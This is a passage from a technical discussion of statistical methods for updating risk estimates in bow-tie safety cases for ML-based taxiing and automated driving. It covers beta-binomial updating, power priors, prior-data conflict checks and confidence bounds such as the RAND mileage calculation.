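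Denney and Pai also revise $\Pr(E_2)$. They suppose that earlier data on runways and weather justify a prior of Beta(10, 190), as if the markings had been obscured in 10 of 200 taxi operations. Failover failed four times in the ten new operations, so they infer that the markings were obscured four times. The posterior is Beta(14, 196), and $\Pr(E_2)$ rises from 0.05 to 0.0667. Together with the revised failover integrity of 0.714, this raises the probability of an overrun from $1.60\times10^{-5}$ to $2.39\times10^{-5}$ per taxi operation in this context.

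The risk ratio is the current estimated probability divided by the approved baseline. Here it is 2.39/1.60, or 1.49, so the estimated risk has risen by about half. The official risk category comes from a grid with five levels of severity, from 1 (catastrophic) to 5 (minimal), and five of probability, from A (frequent) to E (extremely improbable). An overrun with no barriers rates 4A, a medium risk, and the barriers reduce it to 4D, a low risk. After the update it is still 4D. Denney and Pai take this as a sign that the relaxed failover may be acceptable, but add that the risk ratio shows the risk increasing. The ratio is the better guide to drift, because several increases of this size can occur before the category changes, and each would look harmless on its own.

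In the next step of the example, the operator also allows a wider offset from the centreline, so emergency braking acts later. Denney and Pai suppose that the integrity of emergency braking is then about 0.96. The probability of an overrun rises to about $2.4\times10^{-4}$.

| State of the system | Overruns per taxi operation in this context | Ratio to the approved baseline | Ratio to a target of 1 in 100,000 |
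|---|---|---|---|
| As approved | $1.60\times10^{-5}$ | 1 | 1.6 |
| Failover relaxed, markings obscured more often | $2.39\times10^{-5}$ | 1.49 | 2.4 |
| Emergency braking relaxed as well | about $2.4\times10^{-4}$ | about 15 | about 24 |

The last column uses the target for this context alone. The context accounts for a tenth of taxi operations, so even if it uses the whole allowance of one overrun per million operations, it can have at most one per 100,000 of its own. A risk ratio of 1 against the baseline means only that the risk has not changed since approval, so an analyst should calculate both ratios.

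Risk depends on how often a barrier fails, so it can rise sharply even when integrity stays high. The tenfold jump implies that braking's integrity fell from about 0.996 to 0.96, which raised its failures from about 4 to 40 per 1,000 demands. Failover's integrity fell by a similar amount, but its failures rose only from 250 to 286 per 1,000.

Emergency braking has the most influence on the result of any barrier, but the least data. The published figures imply that about one in 170 taxi operations in this context reaches emergency braking. A fleet with ten such operations a day would take more than two years to accumulate 50 demands on the barrier. Even then, a barrier with an integrity of 0.96 would have a 13% chance of showing no failures in all 50.

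### Checking the denominators

The two updates use different counts for the same ten taxi operations. Denney and Pai treat all ten as demands on failover, with six successes and four failures, but count only four occurrences of obscured markings. On this path, obscured markings create the demand on failover, so either the markings were obscured four times and failover failed all four demands, or they were obscured ten times and failover had ten demands.

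The table below recalculates the example with matching counts. The last two rows are not Denney and Pai's figures. Every other barrier on the path cancels out of the ratio, so the ratio depends only on the two revised quantities.

| Count used | Failover integrity | Probability of obscured markings | Change in risk on this path |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published: 10 demands, 4 occurrences | 30/42 = 0.714 | 14/210 = 0.067 | × 1.52 |
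| 4 demands and 4 occurrences | 24/36 = 0.667 | 14/210 = 0.067 | × 1.78 |
| 10 demands and 10 occurrences | 30/42 = 0.714 | 20/210 = 0.095 | × 2.18 |

Using any one number of demands between four and ten consistently gives a factor between 1.78 and 2.18. The published figure is below this range because it combines the more favourable count for the barrier with the more favourable count for the event.

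The ratio is 1.49 for the whole diagram, slightly below the path's 1.52, because the risk from controller malfunctions has not changed. Given these ratios, the path through obscured markings carries about 94% of the baseline risk. With matching counts, the risk ratio for an overrun would therefore be about 1.73 or 2.10.

None of this changes the direction of Denney and Pai's result, but in a real revision the gap could decide whether the operator keeps the relaxed setting. This is easy to check, because the number of demands on a barrier should equal the number of times the events before it occurred and got past any earlier barriers. If the log contains more demands than that, something missing from the diagram is causing the extra ones, such as a shadow that causes the network to make an error on a runway with clear markings.

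### Reading a trend in the risk ratio

Denney and Pai suggest calculating the risk ratio at regular intervals of exposure and fitting a straight line to the results. The sign of the slope shows whether risk is rising or falling, and its size shows how fast. They regard this as a powerful indicator of practical drift.

A single change can also produce a rising line of risk estimates. Suppose that failover's integrity drops from 0.75 to 0.60 on one day and stays there, while the markings don't change. For simplicity, let every batch of ten demands contain exactly four failures. The posterior mean after 10, 20, 30 and 40 demands is 0.714, 0.692, 0.677 and 0.667, so the estimated risk on the path climbs from 1.14 times the baseline to 1.23, 1.29 and 1.33. The actual risk has been 1.6 times the baseline since the day of the drop, and the estimate keeps rising because each batch moves the posterior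 mean closer to 0.60.

To tell a sudden change from gradual loosening, the analyst can also estimate each batch separately. After one sudden change, the separate estimates would stay level at around 1.6, whereas gradual loosening would make them rise. Batches of ten are too small for this, since chance alone would often move a single batch's estimate between 1.0 and 2.2. The cumulative ratios look smoother partly because each one reuses all the data from the previous one. For the same reason, the standard error from an ordinary line fit makes the slope seem more certain than it is.

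Some researchers consider conjugate updating too slow for safety. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Herd and Heinemann, 2026) studies a neural network that detects traffic cones at roadworks. In testing, the network found 2,334 cones and missed 106. With a uniform prior, conjugate updating would lower the estimated detection rate only from 95.6% to 95.2% after ten more misses in a row.

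Their alternative uses subjective logic, which divides confidence in a claim into belief, disbelief and uncertainty. It processes operational data in windows of ten frames, and a frame violates the safety indicator if the network misses at least half the cones in it. The method first adds each window's results to the earlier evidence, much as a Bayesian update would. It then moves some belief directly into disbelief, in proportion to the evidence of violations. In their simulations, confidence falls immediately after a violation and recovers slowly.

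Herd and Heinemann's method suits an alarm better than a risk calculation, because the number it produces is deliberately not a posterior probability and an analyst cannot use it as a barrier integrity in the bow-tie diagram. They regard the method as complementary to Denney and Pai's, and the two have a similar problem with demands. In Herd and Heinemann's method, a frame with no cones in range counts as a success, so confidence in the cone detector can grow on a road without roadworks.

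### Pooling data from before and after a change

The estimate responds slowly because the beta-binomial update assumes that the barrier's integrity is the same for all the data. This is false in the taxiing example, where failover was at its original setting in the 32 flight tests and at the relaxed setting in the ten taxi operations. The two sets of counts are comparable because they use the same definition of a failure, but they come from different barriers. The pooled estimate of 0.714 therefore falls between the two integrities rather than estimating either one.

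Pooling also makes the estimate look too certain. If the analyst restarts from a uniform prior and uses only the ten operations, counting them all as demands like Denney and Pai do, the posterior is Beta(7, 5). Its mean is 0.583, and its middle 95% runs from 0.31 to 0.83. The pooled range was 0.57 to 0.84. The upper ends nearly agree, but pooling has excluded most of the low, unfavorable values on the basis of tests of a setting that is no longer in use.

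The more a barrier has been tested, the longer it can deteriorate before a pooled estimate shows it. If there had been 320 flight tests with 240 successes, four failures in ten operations would lower the estimate only from 0.75 to 0.745.

The analyst should therefore split the record at the date of any known change and keep a separate count for each setting. The analyst can keep the old data on obscured markings, because relaxing failover does not affect how often the markings are visible. The old failover data may still deserve partial weight. Gradual drift has no date at which to split the record, which is another reason to look at recent batches separately.

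### Carrying only the means through the diagram

The beta distribution describes how uncertain each quantity is, but Denney and Pai's software passes only the means through the bow-tie diagram. They acknowledge this and plan to carry the full distributions through. If the quantities in a path are independent, multiplying their means gives the correct mean risk. However, the calculation doesn't show how far the risk might be from that mean.

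Simulation can recover the missing range. The analyst draws one value for the probability of obscured markings and one for the probability that failover fails from their posteriors, multiplies them, and repeats this many thousands of times. With four demands and four occurrences, the posteriors are Beta(14, 196) and Beta(12, 24). The ratio of the path's risk to the approved baseline has a mean of 1.78, but its middle 90% runs from about 0.9 to 2.9. The probability that the risk has risen is about 92%. A decision-maker who sees only the mean ratio cannot tell how much data it is based on.

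Asaadi and colleagues forecast the aircraft's position with a model that divides the true distance from the centreline into nine intervals and gives a probability for each, instead of a single best estimate. The model is designed to spread the probability evenly across the intervals when its inputs differ from the data used to build it, so its forecasts are more uncertain in unfamiliar conditions.

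Multiplying mean failure probabilities can also give the wrong average. If two barriers on a path run identical software that has passed 1,000 tests without a failure, a uniform prior gives a mean failure probability of about 1 in 1,000. Squaring this mean gives about one double failure in a million demands. But both copies have the same unknown failure probability, so if it is higher than expected for one, it is also higher for the other. Averaging the square over the posterior gives about two in a million, even if the copies fail independently on each demand.

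### Barriers that fail together

Multiplying failure probabilities assumes that one barrier's failure does not change the probability that the next will fail, but physical conditions often break that assumption. Werling and colleagues give the example of rain, which shortens the distance at which sensors detect an obstacle and makes the road slippery. Late detection and long stopping distances therefore tend to coincide, and a model that treats them as independent can underestimate the risk. The same is plausible on a wet runway at dusk, where poor visibility affects the camera and standing water affects the brakes.

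The error can be large. Suppose that two barriers each have an average integrity of 0.75, made up of 0.95 in the lighter half of dusk and 0.55 in the darker half. Multiplying the average failure rates gives a 6.25% chance that both fail. Calculating that chance separately for each half and averaging the results gives 10.25%, which is 64% higher. Each barrier's record would still match the safety case's estimate.

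Component testing is also attractive because assuming independence reduces the number of tests needed. In the example with three voting sensors, Werling and colleagues reach an estimate of $1.1\times10^{-5}$ from 1,000 encounters. Testing the combined system as a single unit would take about 100,000 successful stops to reach the same figure. But if dense spray blinded two of the sensors together once in 10,000 encounters, it would add $10^{-4}$ to the failure probability, about nine times the original estimate, and there is a 90% chance that it would never occur in the 1,000 tests. Werling and colleagues support the independence assumption with technical measures, such as different kinds of sensor trained on separate data. Where they can identify a common cause, they recommend splitting the data by it and estimating the failure probabilities separately.

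Joint failures are hard to estimate directly because they are rare. *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* considers a group of four similar components. In 36 recorded failures, one component failed alone 35 times and two failed together once. A uniform prior adds one to each of the four possible outcomes, so the estimated probability that a failure involves all four components is 1 in 40, although none of the recorded failures did. Adding a half to each instead would give about 1 in 76. According to the paper, the prior influences such estimates too strongly. In a bow-tie diagram, the practical difficulty is that operational data correct the individual integrities long before they provide much information about joint failures.

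Another approach, used by Hartsell, Ramakrishna and colleagues in *ReSonAte*, replaces each barrier's fixed integrity in a bow-tie diagram with a function of weather, component faults and monitor readings. In their simulated car, emergency braking has a 0.833 probability of working in the lightest rain and 0.056 in the heaviest, and never works if the radar has failed. They use these functions to estimate risk while the car is driving. To revise the estimate between missions, an analyst could calculate the risk under each set of conditions and average the results, weighted by how often each set occurs. The calculation would then account for barriers that weaken in the same weather.

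This needs much more data, since every barrier needs an estimate for every combination of conditions. Hartsell and colleagues reduce the amount needed by measuring the effect of each condition separately and combining the results, but this can miss effects that occur only when conditions combine. Werling and colleagues show this with synthetic data for a sensor that has to detect a vehicle intruding into the lane. The intruder's angle affects the detection distance at 17 metres per second but not at 8. Changing one factor at a time from the lower speed did not reveal any effect of the angle in 100 experiments, whereas testing every combination of factors revealed it in 96.

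## Deciding how much weight the test results keep

The beta-binomial update gives each flight test the same weight as each taxi operation. An analyst can instead give the tests a fraction of that weight or drop them altogether. Medical researchers face the same choice when they reuse patients from an old clinical trial in the comparison group of a new one, and statisticians developed most of the methods below for that purpose. *Summarising salient information on historical controls* considers it appropriate to discard the old data if the two groups differ irreconcilably. It accepts simple pooling only if both groups come from essentially the same study, which is seldom true.

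Denney and Pai fully pool the flight tests and taxi operations, assuming the safety case has already shown that the tests are representative of operation. Whether that assumption holds depends largely on how the test team chose the tests.

### How the choice of tests biases the estimate

If the team draws test conditions at random from the operational profile, the results have no bias towards success or failure. They may still deserve less than full weight, because the profile may be a guess or the tests may not be independent. Suppose the team flew the 32 tests on four evenings, eight on each. If results from the same evening have a correlation of 0.3, the 32 tests contain about as much information as 10 independent ones. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) finds that assuming independence can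 make an assessment extremely optimistic, since software with an undesirably high failure probability can be very likely to complete a long test campaign without failing.

Deliberately hard tests make the estimated integrity too low. Suppose the team covered the markings completely in 16 of 32 tests, and failover worked in 10 of those. In the other 16 the markings were only worn, and failover worked in 14. The estimate from all the tests is 24/32, or 0.75. But if completely covered markings make up only a tenth of real demands and worn markings the rest, the expected integrity in service is 0.85.

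An estimate that is too low can hide a decline, even if it seems cautious. If the test estimate is 0.75 and integrity in service falls from 0.85 to 0.75, the field record will match the test record. Discounting the tests does not help, because the discounted results still centre on 0.75, only with more uncertainty. When the bias is known, the analyst should estimate integrity separately for each operating condition and then combine the estimates using the operational profile.

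A hard test can also be harder for one system than for another. *From the Lab to the Street* (2017) points out that each automated vehicle has its own worst-case manoeuvres, so worst-case tests cannot reveal a vehicle's expected safety performance. It proposes concentrating dangerous encounters into a shorter test and using a record of 213,309 miles of driving to keep track of how often they occur on real roads. Easy tests have the opposite bias. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) observes that a developer can accumulate miles on empty roads. Pooling those miles with city driving would make the car look too safe.

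Simulation can bias the estimate in either direction. A simulator that leaves out a difficulty makes the system look better than it is. One without shadows, for example, would have missed the early TaxiNet's afternoon failures. Unrealistic images could also cause failures that would never happen on a real runway. Eisemann, Fehling-Kaschek and colleagues (2024), in *An Approach to Systematic Data Acquisition and Data-Driven Simulation*, argue that simulation can replace real tests only if developers measure how well it represents reality and under what conditions. They find that the real data needed for this measurement are scarce in automated driving, especially data on how people behave in traffic.

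### Checking for prior–data conflict

Evans and Moshonov (2006), in *Checking for Prior-Data Conflict*, test for a conflict by calculating how probable each possible result was under the prior, before the data arrived. With a Beta($\alpha$, $\beta$) prior, the probability of $t$ occurrences in $n$ operations is

$$m(t)=\binom{n}{t}\frac{B(\alpha+t,\;\beta+n-t)}{B(\alpha,\beta)},$$

where $B$ is the beta function. The analyst adds up the probabilities of every result that was no more likely than the observed one. A very small total indicates a conflict. In Evans and Moshonov's example, the prior is Beta(5, 20), with a mean of 0.2, and there are ten trials. Nine successes give a total of about 0.0001, which is a clear conflict, while one success gives 0.74.

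In the taxiing example, the prior for obscured markings was Beta(10, 190), which predicts an average of 0.5 occurrences in ten taxi operations. Denney and Pai infer four. Under this prior, the probability of four or more was 0.0016. The ten operations on their own suggest a rate of 0.40, but the pooled estimate rises only from 0.05 to 0.067. The middle 95% of the posterior runs from about 0.04 to 0.10, so an analyst who looked only at the posterior would not see that the operations conflict with the prior. If the markings really were obscured 40% of the time, the pooled estimate would need about 200 operations to get halfway from 0.05 to 0.40.

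The check shows that something is wrong, but not what. Ground crews may have stopped repainting the markings, or the 200 earlier operations may have taken place in better light. Evans and Moshonov recommend checking the statistical model before the prior. If all four occurrences happened on one foggy evening, the operations were not independent, and the prior may be fine.

The barrier data show no such conflict. With the Beta(24, 8) prior, the probability of at least four failures in ten demands was 25%. Including zero failures, because that outcome was also less likely than four, brings the total to 33%.

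This result depends on Denney and Pai's mismatched counts. If there were four demands and four occurrences, failover failed every time, which had a probability of 0.006 under the prior. If there were ten of each, the markings were obscured in every operation, which had a probability of about 3 in a trillion. Either way, at least one of the two priors conflicts with the data.

Passing the check is weak evidence that tests and operation agree. With ten demands, the total falls below 5% only if failover fails at least six times. A barrier whose integrity had dropped to 0.50 would fail at least six times in only 38% of cases.

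Nuclear analysts often use industry-wide failure rates as the prior for a particular plant. *Appendix B Generic Failure Data* passes on a similar safeguard, a warning to check that the prior and the plant's data are consistent before combining them.

### Discounting the tests with a power prior

Ibrahim and Chen (2000), in *Power Prior Distributions for Regression Models*, proposed raising the likelihood of the earlier data to a power between 0 and 1. If $D_0$ is the earlier data, $\theta$ the unknown quantity and $\pi_0(\theta)$ the prior from before any data, the power prior is

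$$\pi(\theta\mid D_0,a_0)\propto L(\theta\mid D_0)^{a_0}\,\pi_0(\theta).$$

The weight $a_0$ controls how much the test data count, from 0, where the analyst ignores them, to 1, where the analyst pools them fully with the field data. For successes and failures, the analyst multiplies the test counts by $a_0$ before adding them to the field counts. At a weight of one quarter, the 24 successes and 8 failures become 6 and 2, as if there had been only eight tests.

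The table below applies three weights to failover, using Denney and Pai's six successes and four failures in ten taxi operations. Like their calculation, it uses raw counts with no other prior.

| Weight of the 32 tests | Posterior | Mean integrity | Middle 95% | Probability that integrity is below 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Beta(30, 12) | 0.714 | 0.57 to 0.84 | 0.2% |
| One quarter | Beta(12, 6) | 0.667 | 0.44 to 0.86 | 7% |
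| Zero | Beta(6, 4) | 0.600 | 0.30 to 0.86 | 25% |

The mean changes modestly, but the probability that failover works less than half the time rises more than a hundredfold. An analyst who reports only the means would miss most of the weight's effect. Starting from a uniform prior would lower the means slightly, to 0.705, 0.650 and 0.583.

The weight is hard to choose. One option is to set it using the conflict check. *Elicitation, measuring bias, checking for prior-data conflict and inference* (2017) suggests replacing a conflicting prior with a weaker one that avoids the conflict. For the obscured markings, starting from a uniform prior, the weight of the 200 earlier operations would have to be cut to that of about 13 for the check's result to reach 5%. The estimate would then be 0.23 instead of 0.067. However, this method uses the field data both to set the weight and to update the estimate,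 so the posterior will look more certain than it should.

### Hierarchical models

A hierarchical model bases the discount on how much the true value varies from one setting to another. It treats integrity in flight tests and integrity in service as two draws from a common distribution with standard deviation $\tau$. If $\tau$ is zero, the two integrities are identical and the analyst should pool the two sets of data. The larger $\tau$ is, the less the tests reveal about service.

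Chen and Ibrahim (2006), in *The Relationship Between the Power Prior and Hierarchical Models*, show that the two approaches can give the same answer. For normally distributed measurements with a flat prior on the common mean, they match exactly when

$$a_0=\frac{1}{1+2n_0\tau^2/\sigma_0^2},$$

where $n_0$ is the number of earlier observations and $\sigma_0^2$ is the variance of a single one. The formula is only approximate for successes and failures, but it turns an abstract weight into a question that an engineer can answer. For a barrier with an integrity of 0.75, $\sigma_0^2$ is about 0.19. Suppose that integrity typically varies by 10 percentage points between settings, so that $\tau$ is 0.1. The 32 flight tests then deserve a weight of 0.23 and count as about 7 taxi operations.

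With the same $\tau$, 320 flight tests would count as about 9 operations, and no number of tests could count as 10. More testing gives a more precise estimate of integrity in the test setting, but the analyst still does not know how far service differs from that setting. The results of a large test campaign can therefore keep full weight only if there is good reason to believe that $\tau$ is close to zero.

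### Letting the data influence the discount

A robust mixture prior includes both possibilities, that the tests are relevant and that they are not. Schmidli and colleagues proposed the method for clinical trials. *Including historical control data in simultaneous inference for pre-clinical multi-arm studies* (2026) interprets the two parts as competing models, one that borrows from the earlier data and one that ignores them. For failover, the prior could be

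$$w\,\text{Beta}(24,8)+(1-w)\,\text{Beta}(1,1),$$

where $w$ is the probability that the flight tests are relevant. As *Selection Bias in Hybrid Randomized Controlled Trials using External Controls* (2025) explains, the analyst updates each beta distribution as usual and then updates the weights with a Bayes factor, which compares how well each part predicted the new data.

If $w$, the probability that the tests are relevant, starts at 50%, four failures in ten demands raise it to only 61%, and the estimated integrity is 0.66. Four failures had a probability of 0.140 under the Beta(24, 8) part and 0.091 under the uniform part, which gives every count from zero to ten the same probability. No result from ten demands could have raised $w$ above 74%. With the Jeffreys prior instead of the uniform as the vague part, $w$ would have risen to 69%.

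When the earlier and new data conflict, as they do for obscured markings, the mixture gives the 200 earlier operations little weight. Beta(10, 190) gave exactly four occurrences in the ten taxi operations a probability of 0.0014, so the probability that the earlier data are relevant falls from 50% to under 2%, and the estimate rises to 0.41. An analyst who was initially 90% sure that the earlier data were relevant would end up at 12%, with an estimate of 0.37. The new estimate depends almost entirely on the ten taxi operations, so it is very uncertain. With those ten alone and a uniform prior, the middle 95% runs from 0.17 to 0.69.

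Another method, the normalized power prior, treats $a_0$ as unknown and gives it its own prior. With a uniform prior on $a_0$, the average weight of the flight tests starts at 0.50, and the ten taxi operations raise it to about 0.55. For the markings, the average weight falls only to about 0.30 despite the conflict, and the estimated probability of obscured markings is about 0.15. Three reasonable methods give estimates of 0.07, 0.15 and 0.41 for this probability.

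More operations of the same kind would not fully solve the problem. In *Normalized power priors always discount historical data*, Pawel, Aust and colleagues (2022) examine two trials of a drug for infectious diarrhoea. The outcome occurred in 214 of 302 patients on the drug (70.9%) in one trial and 193 of 270 (71.5%) in the other. Although these rates are nearly identical, the posterior for the weight hardly differed from its uniform prior. Pawel and colleagues prove that even if the two sets of data agree perfectly and become infinitely large, the average weight rises only from 0.5 to 0.6.

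The weight is hard to estimate because it describes differences between data sets, and there are only two data sets. A thousand more taxi operations would measure the integrity in service very precisely but would still provide only one comparison between testing and service. Disagreement between the two data sets is more informative about the weight than agreement. According to *ANPP* (2024), if there is any discrepancy, the weight converges to zero as data accumulate. A method that sets the weight automatically may therefore discard a large and useful test campaign over a trivial difference.

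To learn how much to trust tests, a developer needs several past comparisons between tests and service. If it has test and service records for ten earlier barriers, it can estimate $\tau$ from how much the two records differed for each barrier. Reliability engineers already use hierarchical models to combine related records. *Comment* (2006), a response to a paper on using expert judgement in reliability, describes TRACS, a system that the defence company QinetiQ uses for military vehicles. TRACS estimates failure rates from families of similar components, then updates the vehicle's reliability with data from prototype tests, system trials and pre-production.

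### When full weight is justified

The best argument for giving the test results full weight is that operational data are scarce. Ten taxi operations alone are compatible with an integrity anywhere from 0.30 to 0.86, too wide a range to support most decisions. Flight tests are also better documented than ordinary service. If the team drew the tests at random from the operational profile, and nobody has changed the barrier since, discounting them wastes good evidence. *The Optimal Discounting Parameter of the Power Prior under Predictive Log-Loss* (2026) likewise concludes that fully compatible earlier data should keep their full weight.

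Discounting the test results can also make the estimate less cautious. If failover had failed only once in the ten taxi operations, giving the tests full weight would yield an integrity of 33/42, or 0.79, while discarding them would yield 0.90. An operator with poor test results and a short run of good luck in operation would therefore have an incentive to call the tests unrepresentative.

The argument against giving test results full weight is that a long test record can hide deterioration. Chen, Santos and colleagues (2026) warn in *From priors to performance* that, in medicine, borrowing too freely from earlier data can cause bias and raise the false-positive rate when old and new data conflict. In a safety case, the corresponding error is accepting a barrier that no longer works well enough.

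One compromise is to pool the data unless a statistical test finds a significant difference. *Selection Bias in Hybrid Randomized Controlled Trials Using External Controls* calls this test-then-pool. It compares the two groups with Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts. For failover, the p-value is 0.43, so the analyst would pool. But with ten demands, the result would reach significance at the usual 5% level only if there were at least seven failures. If a barrier had deteriorated from 0.75 to 0.50, the test would miss the change 83% of the time, and the analyst would give the outdated test results full weight.

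Giving the test results full weight therefore requires an argument that tests and service are alike, and finding no significant difference between them is not enough. The taxiing example lacks such an argument because the operator relaxed failover after the flight tests, so a weight of a quarter or less is easier to defend. For automated vehicles, *Closed-Loop Policies for Operational Tests of Safety-Critical Systems* (2017) lists similar earlier systems, more frequent hazardous events and simulation as possible sources for a prior, but says that any serious user must be able to justify the choice.

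### Reporting results under several weights

Since the data rarely determine the weight, Ibrahim and Chen advise against relying on a single choice. One of their examples combines an AIDS trial of 183 patients with an earlier trial of 823. When they gave the earlier trial an average weight of 0.26, the 95% interval for the effect of treatment ran from −0.77 to 0.14, which includes zero. At an average weight of 0.53, it ran from −0.72 to −0.01, which just excludes zero. A reader who saw only the second result would not know that it depended on the weight.

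For a barrier or event probability, an analyst can proceed as follows:

1. Before looking at the field data, record how the team chose the tests and select a main weight, with reasons. If there is a basis for estimating $\tau$, use it. Fixing the weight in advance prevents anyone from choosing it to get a convenient answer.
2. Run the conflict check on every prior, and investigate any conflict before combining the data.
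3. Calculate the posterior at the main weight and at full, quarter and zero weight, and report the range as well as the mean.
4. Carry each result through the bow-tie diagram to the accident risk, giving different quantities different weights where appropriate.
5. Report the weight at which the decision would change.

The table below does this for the path from obscured markings to an overrun. Each entry is the estimated risk on that path divided by its approved baseline, using Denney and Pai's published counts.

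| | Markings data at full weight | At quarter weight | At zero weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Failover tests at full weight** | 1.5 | 2.5 | 9.1 |
| **At quarter weight** | 1.8 | 2.9 | 10.7 |
| **At zero weight** | 2.1 | 3.5 | 12.8 |

The estimated risk depends far more on the weight given to the earlier markings data than on the weight given to the flight tests. Discarding the flight tests raises the estimate by 40%, while discarding the earlier markings data multiplies it by six. This fits the conflict check, since Evans and Englert note that Bayesian conclusions can be expected to be robust to the prior only when the prior and the data do not conflict.

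*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* distinguishes a robust analysis, which looks at the gap between the highest and lowest results, from a conservative one, which checks whether the worst result would still be acceptable. In this table the highest result is more than eight times the lowest, so the analysis is not robust. Suppose the operator must restore the original failover setting if the risk on this path exceeds three times its baseline. The relaxed setting passes if the markings data get full weight and fails if they get no weight, however the analyst treats the flight tests. The most useful next step is therefore to inspect the runway to find out how often the markings are obscured, which would do more to settle the decision than another 32 flight tests.

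## Confidence bounds and alarms without a prior

The estimates in the previous section varied by a factor of eight depending on how much weight the earlier data received. A frequentist analyst avoids choosing a weight by using no prior, so the result depends only on the counts, the plan for collecting them and a confidence level.

### When nothing has failed

Suppose a barrier has passed all $n$ of its tests, and let $p$ be the unknown probability that it fails on one demand. The chance of such a clean record is $(1-p)^n$. The analyst finds the value of $p$ at which this chance is exactly 5% and rules out anything higher:

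$$(1-p_U)^n=0.05,\qquad p_U=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

The approximation, which statisticians call the rule of three, works because $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small. For a barrier with 32 flight tests and no failures, it gives a failure probability of at most 0.094, and the exact formula gives 0.089. The 3 becomes 4.6 at 99% confidence and 0.7 at 50%.

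### When some demands have failed

With $k$ failures, the analyst looks for the value of $p$ at which a record this good or better would have a 5% chance:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}p_U^{\,i}(1-p_U)^{n-i}=0.05.$$

This is the exact binomial, or Clopper–Pearson, bound. For perception failover, 8 failures in 32 flight tests give an upper bound of 0.41 on the failure probability, and so a lower bound of 0.59 on integrity. The taxi operations, with 4 failures in 10, give a lower bound of only 0.30 on integrity.

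For events that analysts count over hours or miles, the Poisson distribution replaces the binomial. After $k$ events are observed, the analyst finds the expected count at which $k$ or fewer events would have a 5% chance, then divides it by the exposure. This expected count is 3.00 for no events, 4.74 for one, 6.30 for two and 7.75 for three. Three controller malfunctions in 200 hours of service give a 95% upper bound of 7.75/200, or 0.039 per hour, against a simple estimate of 0.015.

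### The RAND calculation

In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the RAND Corporation, applied the zero-failure bound to driverless cars. US drivers had 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that a driverless car is no worse, its developer needs

$$n=\frac{3.00}{1.09\times10^{-8}}\approx 275\text{ million miles}$$

without a fatality. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years.

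This is the smallest possible requirement, and a good car would probably not meet it at the first attempt. A car 20% safer than human drivers has only a 9% chance of covering 275 million miles without a fatality, and one that is 90% safer has a 74% chance. Each fatality raises the requirement:

| Fatalities so far | Miles needed to show parity with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million |
| 1 | 435 million |
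| 2 | 578 million |
| 3 | 711 million |
| 10 | 1.56 billion |

Kalra and Paddock also calculate the mileage for stronger claims, and people who cite the results often mix them up:

- Estimating a fatality rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles to within 20% takes 8.8 billion miles, enough for about 96 fatalities.
- Showing that a car is safer than human drivers, when it is in fact 20% safer, takes 5 billion miles for a 50% chance of success and 11 billion for an 80% chance.
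- If the car is only 5% safer, an 80% chance of success takes 215 billion miles, or nearly 10,000 years for the same fleet.

The chance of detecting a difference that really exists is the power of a test. For a human rate $\lambda_0$ and a true driverless rate $\lambda_1$, Kalra and Paddock's formula is

$$n=\lambda_1\left(\frac{1.645+z}{\lambda_0-\lambda_1}\right)^2,$$

where 1.645 comes from the 95% confidence level, and $z$ is 0 for 50% power and 0.842 for 80%.

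Their arithmetic is correct, but their formula approximates the Poisson distribution with a normal one. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that this is inaccurate when crashes are few, and proposes a method for zero to ten fatal crashes. The objection matters little for a 20% improvement, since 11 billion miles would include about 99 fatalities, and an exact calculation gives about 13 billion miles. But for a car that is 90% safer, the formula gives 70 million miles, which cannot be right because even a record with no fatalities needs 275 million. The exact answer is 435 million miles with one fatality allowed. Kalra and Paddock recommend the normal approximation only when an analyst expects more than 30 failures.

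They also treat the human fatality rate as known and fixed. That rate fell from 1.73 fatalities per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, so a car that is as safe as today's drivers may not be as safe as drivers ten years from now.

### Comparing tests with operation

A frequentist can also ask whether failover performs differently in service than it did in testing. The flight tests and taxi operations together contain 42 demands and 12 failures, if all ten operations count as demands. If the setting made no difference, the 12 failures would be scattered at random among the 42 demands. Fisher's exact test calculates the chance that four or more of them would then land among the ten taxi operations, which is 0.30. (The 0.43 in the previous section also counted differences in the other direction.)

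A one-sided p-value of 0.30 is weak evidence that failover has deteriorated. It does not mean there is a 30% probability that nothing has changed, and it is no evidence that tests and operation are alike. With the existing flight-test record, a significance test at the 5% level has a 17% chance of detecting a fall in integrity to 0.50 with ten demands, 68% with 40 and 90% with 100.

To support a claim that the two integrities are the same, the analyst has to reverse the burden of proof. An equivalence test assumes that they differ by at least a margin chosen in advance and requires the data to rule that out. If only a decline matters, the analyst can use the one-sided version, called a non-inferiority test. Kalra and Paddock mention that this test could reduce the number of miles needed, if the public would accept cars that are probably no worse than human drivers but might be slightly worse.

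Suppose the operator can tolerate a loss of up to 10 percentage points. The observed change is a loss of 15 points, with an approximate 90% interval from a loss of 43 points to a gain of 13. The interval extends far beyond the 10-point limit, so the data do not rule out an unacceptable loss.

More taxi operations alone might never settle whether the barrier's integrity is lower in service than in the flight tests. Even if an unlimited number of operations showed an integrity of exactly 0.75, the estimate from the 32 flight tests is uncertain enough that a loss of about 13 points would still be possible. If the barrier is unchanged, an 80% chance of passing the non-inferiority test requires about 230 flight tests and 230 demands in service.

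Comparing service with a fixed requirement takes less data than comparing it with the flight-test results. If the safety case needs an integrity of at least 0.65 and the true value is 0.75, about 130 demands give an 80% chance of demonstrating that the requirement is met, regardless of the flight-test results. This comparison is also usually more useful, since passengers depend on the barrier being good enough, not on whether it matches a test result.

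### What happens when the analyst keeps looking

All of these calculations assume that the analyst fixes the amount of data in advance and analyses it once, which is rare in operational monitoring. Recalculating a 95% bound after every new result makes a false alarm more likely.

For roughly normal data and evenly spaced checks, a test with a 5% error rate produces at least one false alarm 14% of the time over five checks, 19% over ten and 37% over a hundred. If the checks never stop, a false alarm is certain.

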